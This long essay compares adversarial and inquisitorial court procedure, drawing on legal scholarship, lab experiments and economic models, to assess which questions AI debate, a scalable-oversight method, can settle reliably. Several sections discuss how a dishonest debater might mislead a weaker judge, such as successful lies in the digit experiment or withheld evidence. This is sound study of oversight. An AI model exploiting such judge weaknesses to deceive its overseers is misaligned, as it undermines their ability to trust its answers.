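# Which questions adversarial argument resolves and which it distorts, from court experiments to AI debate

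## Two ways to put a question to a judge, and the AI version

Courts settle disputed questions of fact in two main ways. In adversarial procedure, opposing parties find and present the evidence, and a passive judge decides between them. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge or a neutral investigator controls the search for evidence and the questioning. Common-law countries such as England and the United States lean towards the adversarial model, and most of continental Europe towards the inquisitorial one. Lawyers had already argued for at least a century about which model gets closer to the truth when Damaska compared the two in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* in 1975.

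Since 2018 the lawyers' old disagreement about how opposition affects evidence has also mattered to people who build AI systems, because AI debate, a proposed method of supervision, is structured like an adversarial trial. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, before a judge who knows less or is less capable than they are. The judge may be a person or a weaker model.

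### One traffic death, two procedures

Damaska gives the example of a manslaughter charge for reckless driving. The court has to find out how fast the car was going, what the traffic signals showed and who was driving.

Under adversarial procedure, the prosecution and the defence each look for evidence that supports their own account. Each side's advocate (the lawyer who argues for a party) calls that side's witnesses, often after going over their testimony with them in the office, and draws out whatever helps the client. The opposing advocate then cross-examines each witness, either to attack the witness's reliability or to get useful testimony. The judge or jury listens. A judge may ask an occasional question, but intervening too much can lead a higher court to reverse the judgment, and a judge who comes to the trial knowing nothing about the case will struggle to think of good questions.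 The court therefore hears two alternating one-sided accounts, which leave out any fact that neither advocate sees an advantage in mentioning, such as that the traffic light had been faulty all week.

Under inquisitorial procedure, a state agency gathers the evidence and as a rule sends the court everything it has found. The judge reads a file with summaries of what the witnesses know. All witnesses belong to the court rather than to the prosecution or defence, and a lawyer who coaches one comes close to committing a crime. The judge first asks each witness to tell the story freely, interrupting only to clarify a point or stop a digression, and then asks questions. After that, the parties may ask their own questions, though by then only "a few informational crumbs" remain, in Damaska's phrase. Each side openly argues for its reading of the evidence only in the closing speeches. The defence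 speaks last, and the bench retires to decide.

Real legal systems mix the two. Scandinavian countries and Spain let the parties examine witnesses. Germany's code of criminal procedure has permitted cross-examination since 1877, but Damaska reports that German lawyers do not use the provision. In some American tribunals for minor traffic offences, the adjudicator does the questioning. The neutral investigator is also partly an ideal. In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, a 1998 defence of the American approach, Freedman cites research reporting that examining magistrates in France, Italy and Germany leave most of the investigating to the police, so the trial judge works from what is in effect a police file.

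A judge in an adversarial hearing may also speak. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication by the parties' right to present proofs and arguments for a decision in their favour. In *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator*, he advised labour arbitrators to tell both sides, towards the end of a hearing, which arguments they were finding hard to accept or to answer. "One cannot direct an effective argument into a vacuum," he wrote. On this view, judges in adversarial courts are passive by habit, and adjudication does not require them to be.

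### Fuller's claim and Frank's objection

Fuller also made the best-known argument for opposition. A judge who has to run the inquiry needs a tentative theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant. But once a familiar pattern seems to emerge, the judge labels it and pays less attention to whatever points the other way. Fuller attributed this to a natural tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar", not to laziness or prejudice. He thought a contest between two advocates was the only effective remedy, because it relieves the judge of the need to form a theory early.

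Freedman quotes the passage in full and says that most American lawyers and judges would agree with it. A provision in a code of lawyers' ethics, *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, repeats it almost word for word. Damaska, who is much less enthusiastic about adversarial trials, also accepts that a judge who has read the file will tend to welcome testimony that fits it. He adds that judges are usually aware of the danger, which reduces it somewhat, and that even among psychologists much of the insight rests on intuition. Freedman also cites Bostjan Zupancic, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana and concluded that anyone who opens a file containing only a police report and a prosecutor's request "cannot but be partial". This is one man's experience of one court, though it is what we would expect from Fuller's account.

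The classic objection comes from the American judge Jerome Frank. His book *Courts on Trial* has a chapter on what he called the fight theory and the truth theory of trials, which Bankowski (1981), in *The value of truth*, describes as a "slashing attack" on adversarial methods. Frank objected that advocates are trying to win rather than to inquire, so an advocate who holds a fact that would help the other side has good reason to withhold it. Damaska lists the same problem and adds that cross-examination can make a reliable witness look as doubtful as a liar.

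Marvin Frankel, another judge turned critic, pointed out that people who look for facts in history, geography or medicine do not copy the courtroom. Freedman replies that they often do, and suffer when they don't. Historians check their footnotes more carefully once hostile colleagues have caught someone inventing data, and a patient whose doctor favours radical surgery does well to ask a second doctor who is sceptical of it. This only partly answers Frankel, because the sceptical doctor has examined the patient and has not been paid to argue against the operation.

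Fuller and Frank are mostly talking about different stages of a trial. Fuller's claim is about how the judge treats the evidence, while Frank's is about which evidence reaches the judge. A judge can keep an open mind throughout and still not hear the decisive fact, because both sides left it out.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit on how people can train models. If a person can do a task, developers can train a model on demonstrations. If nobody can do it, as with making a robot do a backflip using awkward controls, people can still rate the model's attempts, provided they recognise a good one. Neither method works when people can't do the task or judge the result. A person who can't tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound will reward both, so training doesn't favour the sound one. Researchers use the term "scalable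 oversight" for attempts to have a less capable evaluator supervise a more capable model, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) treats debate as one of these attempts.

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Go. If a program far stronger than any human proposes a move, a novice has no way to assess it. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for the best reply, then ask the first for its reply to that, and so on to the end of the game. Counting the final score is easy. Debate is meant to do the same for questions in ordinary language, and the rules are short:

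1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to win as often as possible.

During training, the model debates against itself and the verdict is its reward. Once the model is in use, it can stop at step 2 and skip the debate, because training has favoured opening answers that withstand counterarguments.

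The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped a step earlier, the judge would have chosen wrongly with some confidence. A debate should therefore end when a debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. The exchange also follows a single line of argument and leaves out nearly everything else one might say about Alaska and Bali. But if both debaters are strong, their failure to find a better line is evidence about the lines they didn't take. Irving and colleagues support this with a proof that, under ideal play, debate greatly extends the range of questions a limited judge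 can decide.

AI debate rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge may see, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In an informal version of the game, two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge, so a lie about a colour is easy to expose. Suppose the honest player points to the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the animal is a dog, has to call the green a blade of grass and then explain why there is no green just above or below it.

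Irving and colleagues call the premise an empirical matter, and their own formal test of it was small. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few lit pixels. With six pixels picked at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole digit each committed to a label, one true and one false, and took turns choosing the pixels, the true label won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. If the liar could change its label during the game, the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. The gains over random pixels were large, but the conditions were favourable, since both debaters saw everything and neither could fake a pixel. A single honest helper choosing the pixels would presumably have raised the score too.

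An advocate in a trial must argue for the client, but the debaters in the 2018 design choose what to argue for and may agree, so no one has to lie. Most experiments, including the one with digits, remove this choice and assign one debater the false answer, since otherwise there might be no lie to test. Irving and colleagues still thought courts were a useful analogy, because experts there also explain things to people who lack their knowledge, and they suggested that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. Human debaters fall short of the ideal play that the theory assumes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of people debating about short stories, notes that even strong debaters made mistakes such as misreading the text.

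### What a debate has to beat

Whether debate helps depends on what it is compared with. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time, so that the judge cannot do well by always agreeing. The other comparison is the judge-alone baseline, which is the judge's accuracy without hearing any argument. Debate can improve accuracy relative to one and reduce it relative to the other, as a made-up example shows.

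Suppose a judge faces 100 questions with two possible answers each and, working alone, gets 70 right. A persuasive consultant then argues for the right answer on 50 of them and the wrong answer on the other 50. The judge accepts 45 of the right answers but rejects only 15 of the wrong ones, and so gets 60 right. With two debaters instead of the consultant, the judge gets 68 right.

| Procedure (invented figures) | Right out of 100 | Against consultancy | Against the judge alone |
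|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70 | +10 | – |
| Consultancy | 60 | – | −10 |
| AI debate | 68 | +8 | −2 |

If debate beats consultancy but the judge would do better with no help, reporting only the comparison with consultancy makes debate look like a success. Consultancy is still worth measuring, because most people who use AI now ask one model for advice and hope it is honest. When the judge alone can only guess, as with a story the judge has never read, almost any information will improve on the judge's unaided accuracy.

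Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a procedure. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran a series of experiments on legal procedure. According to Crombag's summary in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), they claimed that adversarial procedure is better both at establishing facts and at combating bias. Damaska objected that an early study in the series measured only whether judges resisted an expectation of guilt. The case had no independently right verdict, so the judges who gave in to the expectation might have been right. He also distinguished reducing false convictions from reducing the total number of wrong verdicts, two aims that people often confuse. A procedure that achieves the first need not achieve the second, since it may let more guilty people go.

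A procedure *resolves* a kind of question *reliably* when it makes the judge more accurate than they would be alone and the remaining errors do not favour one kind of answer. It *distorts* a kind of question when it makes the judge less accurate or when the errors do favour one kind of answer. The digit experiment shows why both conditions are needed. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered. The debates produced far fewer mistakes, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, a pattern the average score does not show. Irving and colleagues attribute the clustering to a rule that let debaters reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

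### Four features of a question

Much depends on who holds the decisive evidence. Only one side may know it (private information), or the other side may also know it or have a clue to it (shared information, which the experimental papers call "correlated"). If the driver's phone records would settle the case but the prosecution has never heard of the phone, even a skilled prosecutor can't bring them up. The 2018 design avoids this problem by showing both debaters the same material.

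A decisive fact must also be something a debater can show briefly. Irving and colleagues handle questions about a vast image or the whole internet by letting the debaters reveal small pieces of it. This works only when the pieces are genuine. Two debaters can argue forever about a coin toss if nobody uncovers the coin. The method also works less well when the answer depends on many weak signs taken together, because no single piece settles the question.

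A judge cannot always check what they are shown. A Go novice can count the score at the end of a game, but might learn nothing from reading the decisive line of a proof.

Finally, a question may or may not have a true answer. Damaska's traffic case contains both sorts. The car's speed and what the driver knew are matters of fact, though the second is harder to establish. Whether the driving fell below the proper standard of care is a judgment that can be correct only within a framework of law. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, added that courts handle polycentric questions badly. The parts of such a question depend on one another, so settling one changes the right answer to the rest. On questions of value, an experimenter can still record which debater won, but debate can't improve accuracy when there is no independent right answer.

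## Looking for evidence: when a partisan search finds more

Defenders of adversarial procedure usually say that two opposing sides will look harder for evidence than a neutral investigator. Freedman wrote in 1970 that all the relevant facts are most likely to be "ferreted out" when a skilled advocate for each side investigates from a partisan perspective. Lind, Thibaut and Walker quoted and tested this claim in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973).

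### Buying facts about a stabbing

In the experiment, 104 first-year law students prepared a criminal case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily together. In a tavern, Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something in his direction, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The court had to decide whether Adams had used more force than he needed to defend himself. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and had five opportunities to buy as many or as few facts as they liked from the experimenter. Each new fact cost more points than the last, because facts presumably get harder to find as a real investigation goes on. The students believed that leftover points would raise their pay. After buying facts, they chose which ones to pass on to the judge.

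Half the students worked for a client, and their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student also learned which job the person on the other side had. The experimenters controlled the search results so that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts favoured the student's side.

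Partisan students bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when 25 per cent of the facts favoured their client, about 26 on average against about 20. When half or three quarters of the facts were favourable, the two groups bought similar numbers, and the differences could easily have been chance. Lind and colleagues suggest that a neutral student can stop once they feel confident about the case, while a partisan with mostly bad facts has to keep buying to collect enough of the few good ones.

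Some students had never had a real opponent in the other cubicle, so the researchers paired the students afterwards to see what would reach a judge. The table gives the approximate split of facts each kind of pair found and then presented. In pairs with one partisan, the first figure is that partisan's share.

| Split found | Two neutral searchers | One partisan, one neutral | Two opposed partisans |
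|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | same as above, reversed | 88–12 | same as above, reversed |

The number of different facts presented ranged from about 18 to about 20 per pair, with no reliable difference between the systems. Opposition changed the mix of facts only when that mix was uneven to begin with, and it did not give the judge more facts, as Freedman's claim would suggest it should.

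The change can be traced to how many facts each side bought. When two partisans faced each other over uneven facts, the disadvantaged one bought 27.5 on average and the favoured one 17. If each had handed over only the helpful facts, a quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second, the judge would have received about 7 against 13. That is a split of about 35–65, very close to what the opposed pairs presented. The two partisans together bought 44.5 facts, compared with 42.5 for two neutral students with the same uneven facts, so opposition mostly shifted effort from the stronger side to the weaker one and added little to the total.

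### A correction that can also mislead

Lind and colleagues interpret the shift as protection against unlucky sampling. Suppose the evidence as a whole is balanced, but the facts that happen to turn up favour Zemp by three to one. Two neutral searchers will report that imbalance to the judge, while two partisans will partly correct it because Adams's lawyer keeps looking.

But Adams's lawyer also keeps looking when the evidence really is three to one. The judge then sees the case as closer than it is, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. Their experiment can't show whether lopsided findings are more often accurate or flukes, since they set the proportions themselves and there was no larger body of evidence for the judge to be right or wrong about. As a rough illustration, moving from 25–75 to 36–64 brings the judge 11 points closer to the truth if the true split is 50–50, but 11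 points further from it if the true split is 25–75. If those are the only two possibilities, partisan search reduces the average error only when more than half of such lopsided findings are flukes.

Diamond and Zeisel doubted that working lawyers would behave like the students. In a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book of collected experiments, they pointed out that each student had only one case, while a civil lawyer or an overburdened public defender has many. Faced with bad early evidence, such a lawyer might well try for a plea bargain and spend the time on a case with better prospects. Diamond and Zeisel thought the problem lay in the experiment's design, not in the use of a laboratory, and suggested giving each student a series of cases. The objection is serious because the effect depends on the losing side's extra work. If busy lawyers drop their weak cases, having opposing lawyers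 could make a lopsided case look even more lopsided.

Even a lawyer who wants to keep looking may be unable to pay for it. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) compares the two procedures theoretically and finds that under adversarial procedure, the parties' own wealth is the main limit on what they spend on investigation. Under inquisitorial procedure, the state controls all of that spending. In the paper's model, a given level of justice always costs society less under adversarial procedure, but inquisitorial procedure may still be better because private wealth can produce the wrong level of justice and large inequalities. A poor defendant with a bad start may be unable to fund the extra searching that the correction depends on.

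Diamond and Zeisel also objected that the laboratory versions of the two procedures differed more than real courts do. In European criminal trials, prosecution and defence oppose each other, and in both systems it is mainly the lawyers who suggest what evidence to present. Hardly any real court resembles a pair of searchers neither of whom has a client. Lind and colleagues compared that condition to Soviet criminal trials. They thought West German trials were closer to their mixed pairs, with a defence lawyer who works for the client and a less partisan prosecutor.

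The last two columns of the table matter most for anyone choosing between actual legal systems. When the facts run against the partisan in the mixed pair, the two arrangements give almost the same result, 33–67 and 36–64. The results differ when the facts are balanced or already favour the partisan. The neutral searcher presents both kinds of fact while the partisan presents only one, which consistently tilts the evidence the judge receives by roughly ten points.

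### Why a neutral searcher may stop halfway

The students who served the court had only one reason to shirk, which was the price of the facts. An employer may find it harder to get a full search from a hired investigator. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) uses this problem to explain why organisations hire people to argue for opposite causes. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument, a decision is easier to verify than the quality of the information behind it, so the employer has to base pay on the decision, which works badly with a single investigator.

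*The Internal Organization of Government*, an earlier lecture by Tirole (1993), contains a simple version. A government can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or leave things as they are. Evidence may exist for A, for B or for both. If the investigator finds evidence for only one policy, the government adopts it. If the investigator finds evidence for both or neither, the government changes nothing. Each search takes the investigator some effort and succeeds with a certain probability.

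In an example with invented numbers, each search costs 1 and succeeds 60% of the time, and the investigator earns a fee of 10 if the government adopts either policy.

- An investigator who looks only for evidence in favour of A collects the fee 60% of the time. That is worth 6, or 5 after the cost of the search.
- An investigator who looks for both collects the fee only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. That is worth 4.8, or 2.8 after the cost of two searches.

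The second search takes effort and may also cancel the result of the first. If each search costs K, succeeds with probability x and can earn a fee w, adding the second search changes the investigator's expected earnings by x(1 − 2x)w − K. When x is above one half, this change is negative for any fee, and a larger fee makes it more negative. Paying the investigator when the policy stays unchanged doesn't solve the problem either, because the investigator could earn that money by doing nothing. When x is below one half, a large enough fee works, but it is expensive. With x at 0.4 and K at 1, the fee has to be at least 12.5, so the employer pays at least 6 on average for two searches that cost 2 in total.

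Now suppose the employer hires two people, one for each policy, and pays each only if the government adopts their policy. With x back at 0.6, the advocate for A wins when A's search succeeds and B's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A fee of about 4.17 is enough to cover the cost of searching, and the same holds for B. Both advocates search, and the employer pays 2 on average, which equals the cost of the two searches.

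The advantage of having two investigators disappears if the employer can pay for evidence directly. Tirole notes that a single investigator who earned a fee for each piece of evidence would search just as well as two. In the 2018 design for AI debate, the verdict is the debater's only reward, so Dewatripont and Tirole's reason for having two sides could apply. A developer who could reliably score each piece of evidence would have less need for an opposing debater.

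Using two advocates also creates problems. An advocate looking for evidence for A may find evidence for B and conceal it. If B's advocate has found nothing, the government then leaves a policy unchanged when it should have changed it, which Tirole calls "excessive balancing". *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) finds a similar trade-off with a single adviser. An adviser whose opinion is further from the decision maker's has more reason to gather information, partly to persuade, but reveals less of what they find.

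Timing also affects how much advocates must be paid. Beniers and colleagues let both sides search over two periods. If A's advocate finds evidence early, B's advocate can at best keep the policy unchanged, and has no reason to go on if that outcome pays nothing. The employer then has to offer money for the unchanged policy, and both advocates are paid more than enough to compensate for their effort. If the sides search in turn instead, the second searcher's fee can depend on what the first has found. This is cheaper, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

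### Judging from the most extreme evidence

Even when both sides search hard, the judge has to infer the truth from the evidence they choose to present. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) summarises an optimistic result from a 1996 model by Froeb and Kobayashi. Jurors want to know how often a coin lands heads. The plaintiff reports heads, the defendant reports tails, and each pays for every flip. The jurors mistake these selected reports for a random sample, but in the model's numerical examples they still estimate the frequency of heads correctly.

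A coin that lands heads 75% of the time shows how this can happen. On average, the plaintiff needs 4/3 flips to get one head, and the defendant needs four flips to get one tail. If both spend the same amount, the side favored by the truth finds more evidence, and the jurors hear of three heads for every tail, which is the right proportion.

The result is fragile, however. In the stabbing experiment, the disadvantaged side outspent the other, and the proportions changed. Botelho also reports that when Farmer and Pecorino changed how the model's jurors were biased, the parties' evidence no longer removed the bias and could even make it worse.

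In a later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) treat the two procedures as ways of estimating an unknown quantity. In their adversarial regime, the judge bases the estimate on the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence that each party produces. In the inquisitorial regime, the estimate is the average of a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral, and Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither regime dominates the other.

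A simplified example, not their exact model, shows why the answer depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose ten pieces of evidence each point to a number. One party presents the highest, the other presents the lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint. A neutral investigator averages all ten.

If the evidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true centre is 0.5 and both methods are right on average. But the midpoint varies less from sample to sample, with a variance of 1/264 (about 0.0038) against 1/120 (about 0.0083) for the average. A neutral investigator would need 22 pieces of evidence to match what the two partisans achieve with ten. The midpoint does better because the evidence has hard limits at both ends, so the highest and lowest values locate the centre quite precisely.

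Now suppose most of the values are small and a few are very large, as with the cost of accidents. The exponential is a standard distribution with this shape. If its mean is 1, the lowest of ten values averages 0.1 and the highest about 2.93. Their midpoint therefore averages about 1.51, roughly 50% above the true mean, while the mean of all ten values averages 1. More searching increases the error. With a hundred values, the midpoint averages about 2.6, because the party that wants a high figure can nearly always find a more extreme case.

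Firm limits matter as well as symmetry. With a bell-shaped distribution, which is symmetrical but has no firm limits, the midpoint is right on average but varies more than the mean. A judge who knew the distribution of the evidence and how many cases each side had looked through could correct for the selection, but neither side has a reason to volunteer how many it looked through. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, study a similar problem, using the example of a researcher who looks for one convincing finding to win funding.

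Extreme positions can do well even when nobody hides evidence. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a dispute in which both parties and the court have all the evidence, and the parties compete only over what it means. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits better, both parties offer the best one, because any exaggeration would lose to a slightly more accurate interpretation. If the court makes mistakes, exaggeration becomes a reasonable risk, because a less plausible interpretation wins less often but gains the party more when it does. When the two sides face different trade-offs, they exaggerate by different amounts, and the court's decisions lean on average towards the less likely and more extreme interpretation.

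This lean shrinks as the evidence grows, the opposite of what happened with the accident costs. The results differ because the court in this model sees all the evidence, while the judge of the accident costs sees only two cases drawn from the evidence.

### Spending to win

Searching for evidence also costs money, and some of the spending produces no information. *Rent-Seeking through Litigation* (Parisi, 2000) modelled a lawsuit as a contest in which each party chooses how much effort to put in. An experiment in Lausanne later tested a related model on 234 students, who played doctors and patients. A doctor could pay to be careful, which made harm to the patient less likely. A patient who was harmed could claim 100 units of experimental money. The two then spent money on their cases at the same time. The higher spender won, except that the judge's own inquiry gave whoever was in the right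 a head start, worth 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one.

When the parties went straight to trial, they spent about 53 units each on average under the adversarial version and 41 under the inquisitorial one. The theory had predicted 40 and 15. In games where the parties could settle first, 51% of the adversarial cases and 43.5% of the inquisitorial ones settled. Those who failed to settle spent still more, about 75 and 51. Failing to settle may have made people angry, or those who refused to settle may already have been the most combative.

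Verdicts were also more accurate in the inquisitorial version, but this is weak evidence about real courts. The judge in the experiment always knew which party was right, and the judge's role varied only in how large a head start that party received. In theory, the party in the right would win 52% of cases with the small head start and 74.5% with the large one. The students' spending uncovered no facts, so the experiment measures the waste in a contest but not any value a real search might have.

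### Which questions suit a partisan search

There seems to be no AI debate experiment of this kind, in which opposing debaters use search tools to find their own evidence and present it to a weaker judge. The debaters in the digit experiment could see the whole image, so they chose what to show without having to search for it. For now, expectations about debaters that search have to be based on experiments with law students and on economic models.

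AI debate can avoid some of the problems real lawyers face. A developer can give both debaters the same search budget, and neither has to divide its time among clients. But if both debaters are copies of one model, they may look in the same places and miss the same document, however strong their incentive to win.

A partisan search seems most useful early in an inquiry, when the few facts found so far could easily be unrepresentative. It also suits questions where the evidence for each answer lies in a different place, because someone who has found the evidence for one answer has little reason to look for the rest. The speed of the car in Damaska's manslaughter case is a good candidate for such a search. Witnesses and skid marks may point to different speeds, but the possible range is limited, and the court can learn a good deal from the highest and lowest credible estimates.

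A partisan search is a poor way to find out how common or how large something usually is. If a drug harms one patient in ten thousand, a debater arguing that it is dangerous can search until it finds several real, harrowing cases, and its opponent can reply with several patients who were fine. The judge then sees similar numbers of harmed and unharmed patients, even though harm is very rare. Someone whose reward doesn't depend on the answer should count all the patients.

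## Withheld evidence: when an opponent brings it out

Economists have a fairly strong reply to Frank's objection that advocates hide facts that would help the other side. A judge can learn from a party's silence, and in a two-sided dispute, a fact one party wants to hide is usually one the other wants to show. But the reply depends on several conditions that courts and debates often fail to meet.

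### Why silence should not pay

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) illustrates the reasoning with a game run at Harvard Business School. One player, the sender, sees a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender can show the number or say nothing, but can't lie about it. A second player, in the position of a judge, then guesses the number. The judge earns more the closer the guess is to the number, and the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

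Suppose all senders stay silent. The judge's best guess is then 3, the average. A sender with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show it, and once those senders do, only those with a 1, 2 or 3 stay silent. The guess after silence falls to 2, so senders with a 3 show it too. The guess then falls to 1.5, so senders with a 2 show theirs. Only senders with a 1 are left, so a judge who hears nothing should guess 1. Economists call this process unravelling, and through it the judge learns every number without an opponent's help.

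Unravelling requires a judge who understands the parties' incentives. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that a judge who thinks strategically, and who knows both what facts might exist and what each party wants, may not need competition between the parties at all. If the judge lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition can make up for it when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but not in general.

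The number game shows why if we add an opponent who also sees the number, can also prove it, and wants a low guess. Suppose the judge is naive and guesses 4 whenever nobody speaks. The sender will show a 5, because that raises the guess, and the opponent will show a 1, 2 or 3, because that lowers it. Neither has a reason to show a 4, but then the guess of 4 is right. The same thing happens whatever number the judge starts from, because one of the two parties gains by showing any number that would change the guess.

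Adversarial argument works best when one side withholds evidence and the other brings it out, because the judge has to do almost nothing. Most of the burden falls on the opponent, who must know the withheld fact and be able to prove it with little effort.

### Judges who trust silence too much

The experiment had no opponent, so only the judges' suspicion could counter a sender who withheld evidence. The 324 participants played 45 rounds. At the top of the scale, they mostly behaved as Jin and colleagues expected. Senders showed a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but they showed a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11%.

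When players received no feedback between rounds, judges guessed about 2.25 on average after silence, so senders gained a little by hiding a 2. When asked afterwards what they thought judges would guess, senders were right on average. The judges' mistake was to underestimate how often silence hid a low number. In a version with ten numbers, they guessed 3.4 on average when the hidden number averaged 2.6.

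Some participants switched between the two roles from round to round. They hid their own bad numbers sensibly as senders but trusted other people's silence too much as judges. Being told the true number after every round did help. The average guess after silence fell to about 1.9, and senders gradually moved towards showing everything except the worst numbers.

Courts seldom provide this kind of feedback. A juror may sit on one case in a lifetime, and neither jurors nor judges routinely find out afterwards what a party left out. So it would be unwise to rely on their scepticism alone, and courts still need an opponent who knows the facts to bring out what was withheld. AI debate can provide the feedback if developers train the judge on questions with known answers, because they can tell the judge after each debate what a debater kept back.

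### When a party may have nothing to show

Even a perfectly sceptical judge can't always assume the worst when a sender stays silent. Suppose the sender sees the number only half the time and can't prove not having seen it, so silence may be innocent. If the judge reasons correctly, senders with a 3, 4 or 5 will show it, those with a 1 or 2 will keep quiet, and the best guess after silence is about 2.6. A sender with a 1 therefore gains more than a point and a half by hiding it, and the judge can't prevent this.

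How much an opponent helps depends on what evidence the opponent has. If the opponent also sees the number half the time, independently of the sender, the opponent reveals about half of the 1s the sender hides. If the opponent never sees it, they all stay hidden.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study several parties who may each inform the same judge. Under some conditions, when concealing or falsifying evidence costs money, one party's openness encourages the others to be open as well. But if showing evidence costs money, each party reveals less when it expects the others to reveal more, and adding a party can leave the judge worse off.

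### Counting silence against the better-informed side

If neither side shows anything, the judge still has to decide. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that adversarial procedure has its advantage in this situation. He compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who only hears the parties. In his model, the adversarial procedure does strictly better even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof so as to learn the most from an inconclusive contest.

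An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Shin's model, illustrates the idea. A buyer says a machine left the factory faulty, and the manufacturer says it was sound. Both are equally likely to be right. When the machine was sound, the manufacturer can prove it 80% of the time, because it keeps test records. When it was faulty, the buyer can prove it only 30% of the time. Each side shows any proof that helps its case.

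Out of 100 such disputes, the judge will see no proof in 45. In 10 of these the machine was sound but the manufacturer has lost the records, and in 35 it was faulty but the buyer can't prove it. So when neither side has proof, the buyer is probably right. The judge should count the lack of proof against the manufacturer, who could usually have shown that the machine was sound if it was.

For comparison, suppose an investigating judge finds the proof 55% of the time (the average of 80% and 30%) and otherwise decides by coin toss.

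| Procedure (invented figures) | Wrong decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Judge investigates, and tosses a coin if nothing turns up | 22.5 |
| Parties show evidence, judge tosses a coin after silence | 22.5 |
| Parties show evidence, silence counts against the manufacturer | 10 |
| Parties show evidence, silence counts against the buyer | 35 |

The parties produce no more proof here than the investigator does. The whole gain comes from how the judge interprets silence. A judge who is wrong about which side is better informed does far worse than one who never heard the parties. In this small example, the gain also disappears if both sides are equally likely to have proof, since silence then favours neither.

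Putting the burden of proof on one side can help to justify putting it there. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) builds on a set-up close to Shin's. In its model, the plaintiff loses if neither side produces evidence. This gives the plaintiff more reason to search, and so makes the plaintiff more likely than the defendant to have evidence. Silence from both sides then becomes a good reason to rule against the plaintiff. In one numerical example, the plaintiff finds the evidence about 86% of the time and the defendant about 50%.

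The law sometimes forbids drawing an inference from silence. A driver accused of causing a death presumably knows better than anyone whether he was on the phone, but an American jury may not treat his refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. This rule protects the accused from the state, but it also keeps jurors from using whatever a defendant's silence might reveal.

### What people did with a hidden fact

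Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek tested the two procedures in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). Their cases involved a decisive fact that one party would rather keep hidden. Inquisitorial procedure did better when that fact was private information, and adversarial procedure did better when it was shared information.

The disclosure argument predicts the second result. An opponent who has a clue knows which question to ask and has a strong motive to ask it, while a neutral judge lacks both. An opponent without a clue still has the motive but doesn't know what to ask, which explains why adversarial procedure loses its advantage when information is private. It doesn't explain why inquisitorial procedure should then do better. Perhaps a party finds it harder to dodge a judge's open question than an opponent's badly aimed one.

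In his review of the legal debate, *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, Zywicki agrees that accuracy depends partly on whether each party has some sense of what the other knows. But he also writes that adversarial procedure is especially good at uncovering private information, and cites the stabbing experiment by Lind and colleagues. That experiment can't support the claim, because neither side began with private information that the other had to uncover.

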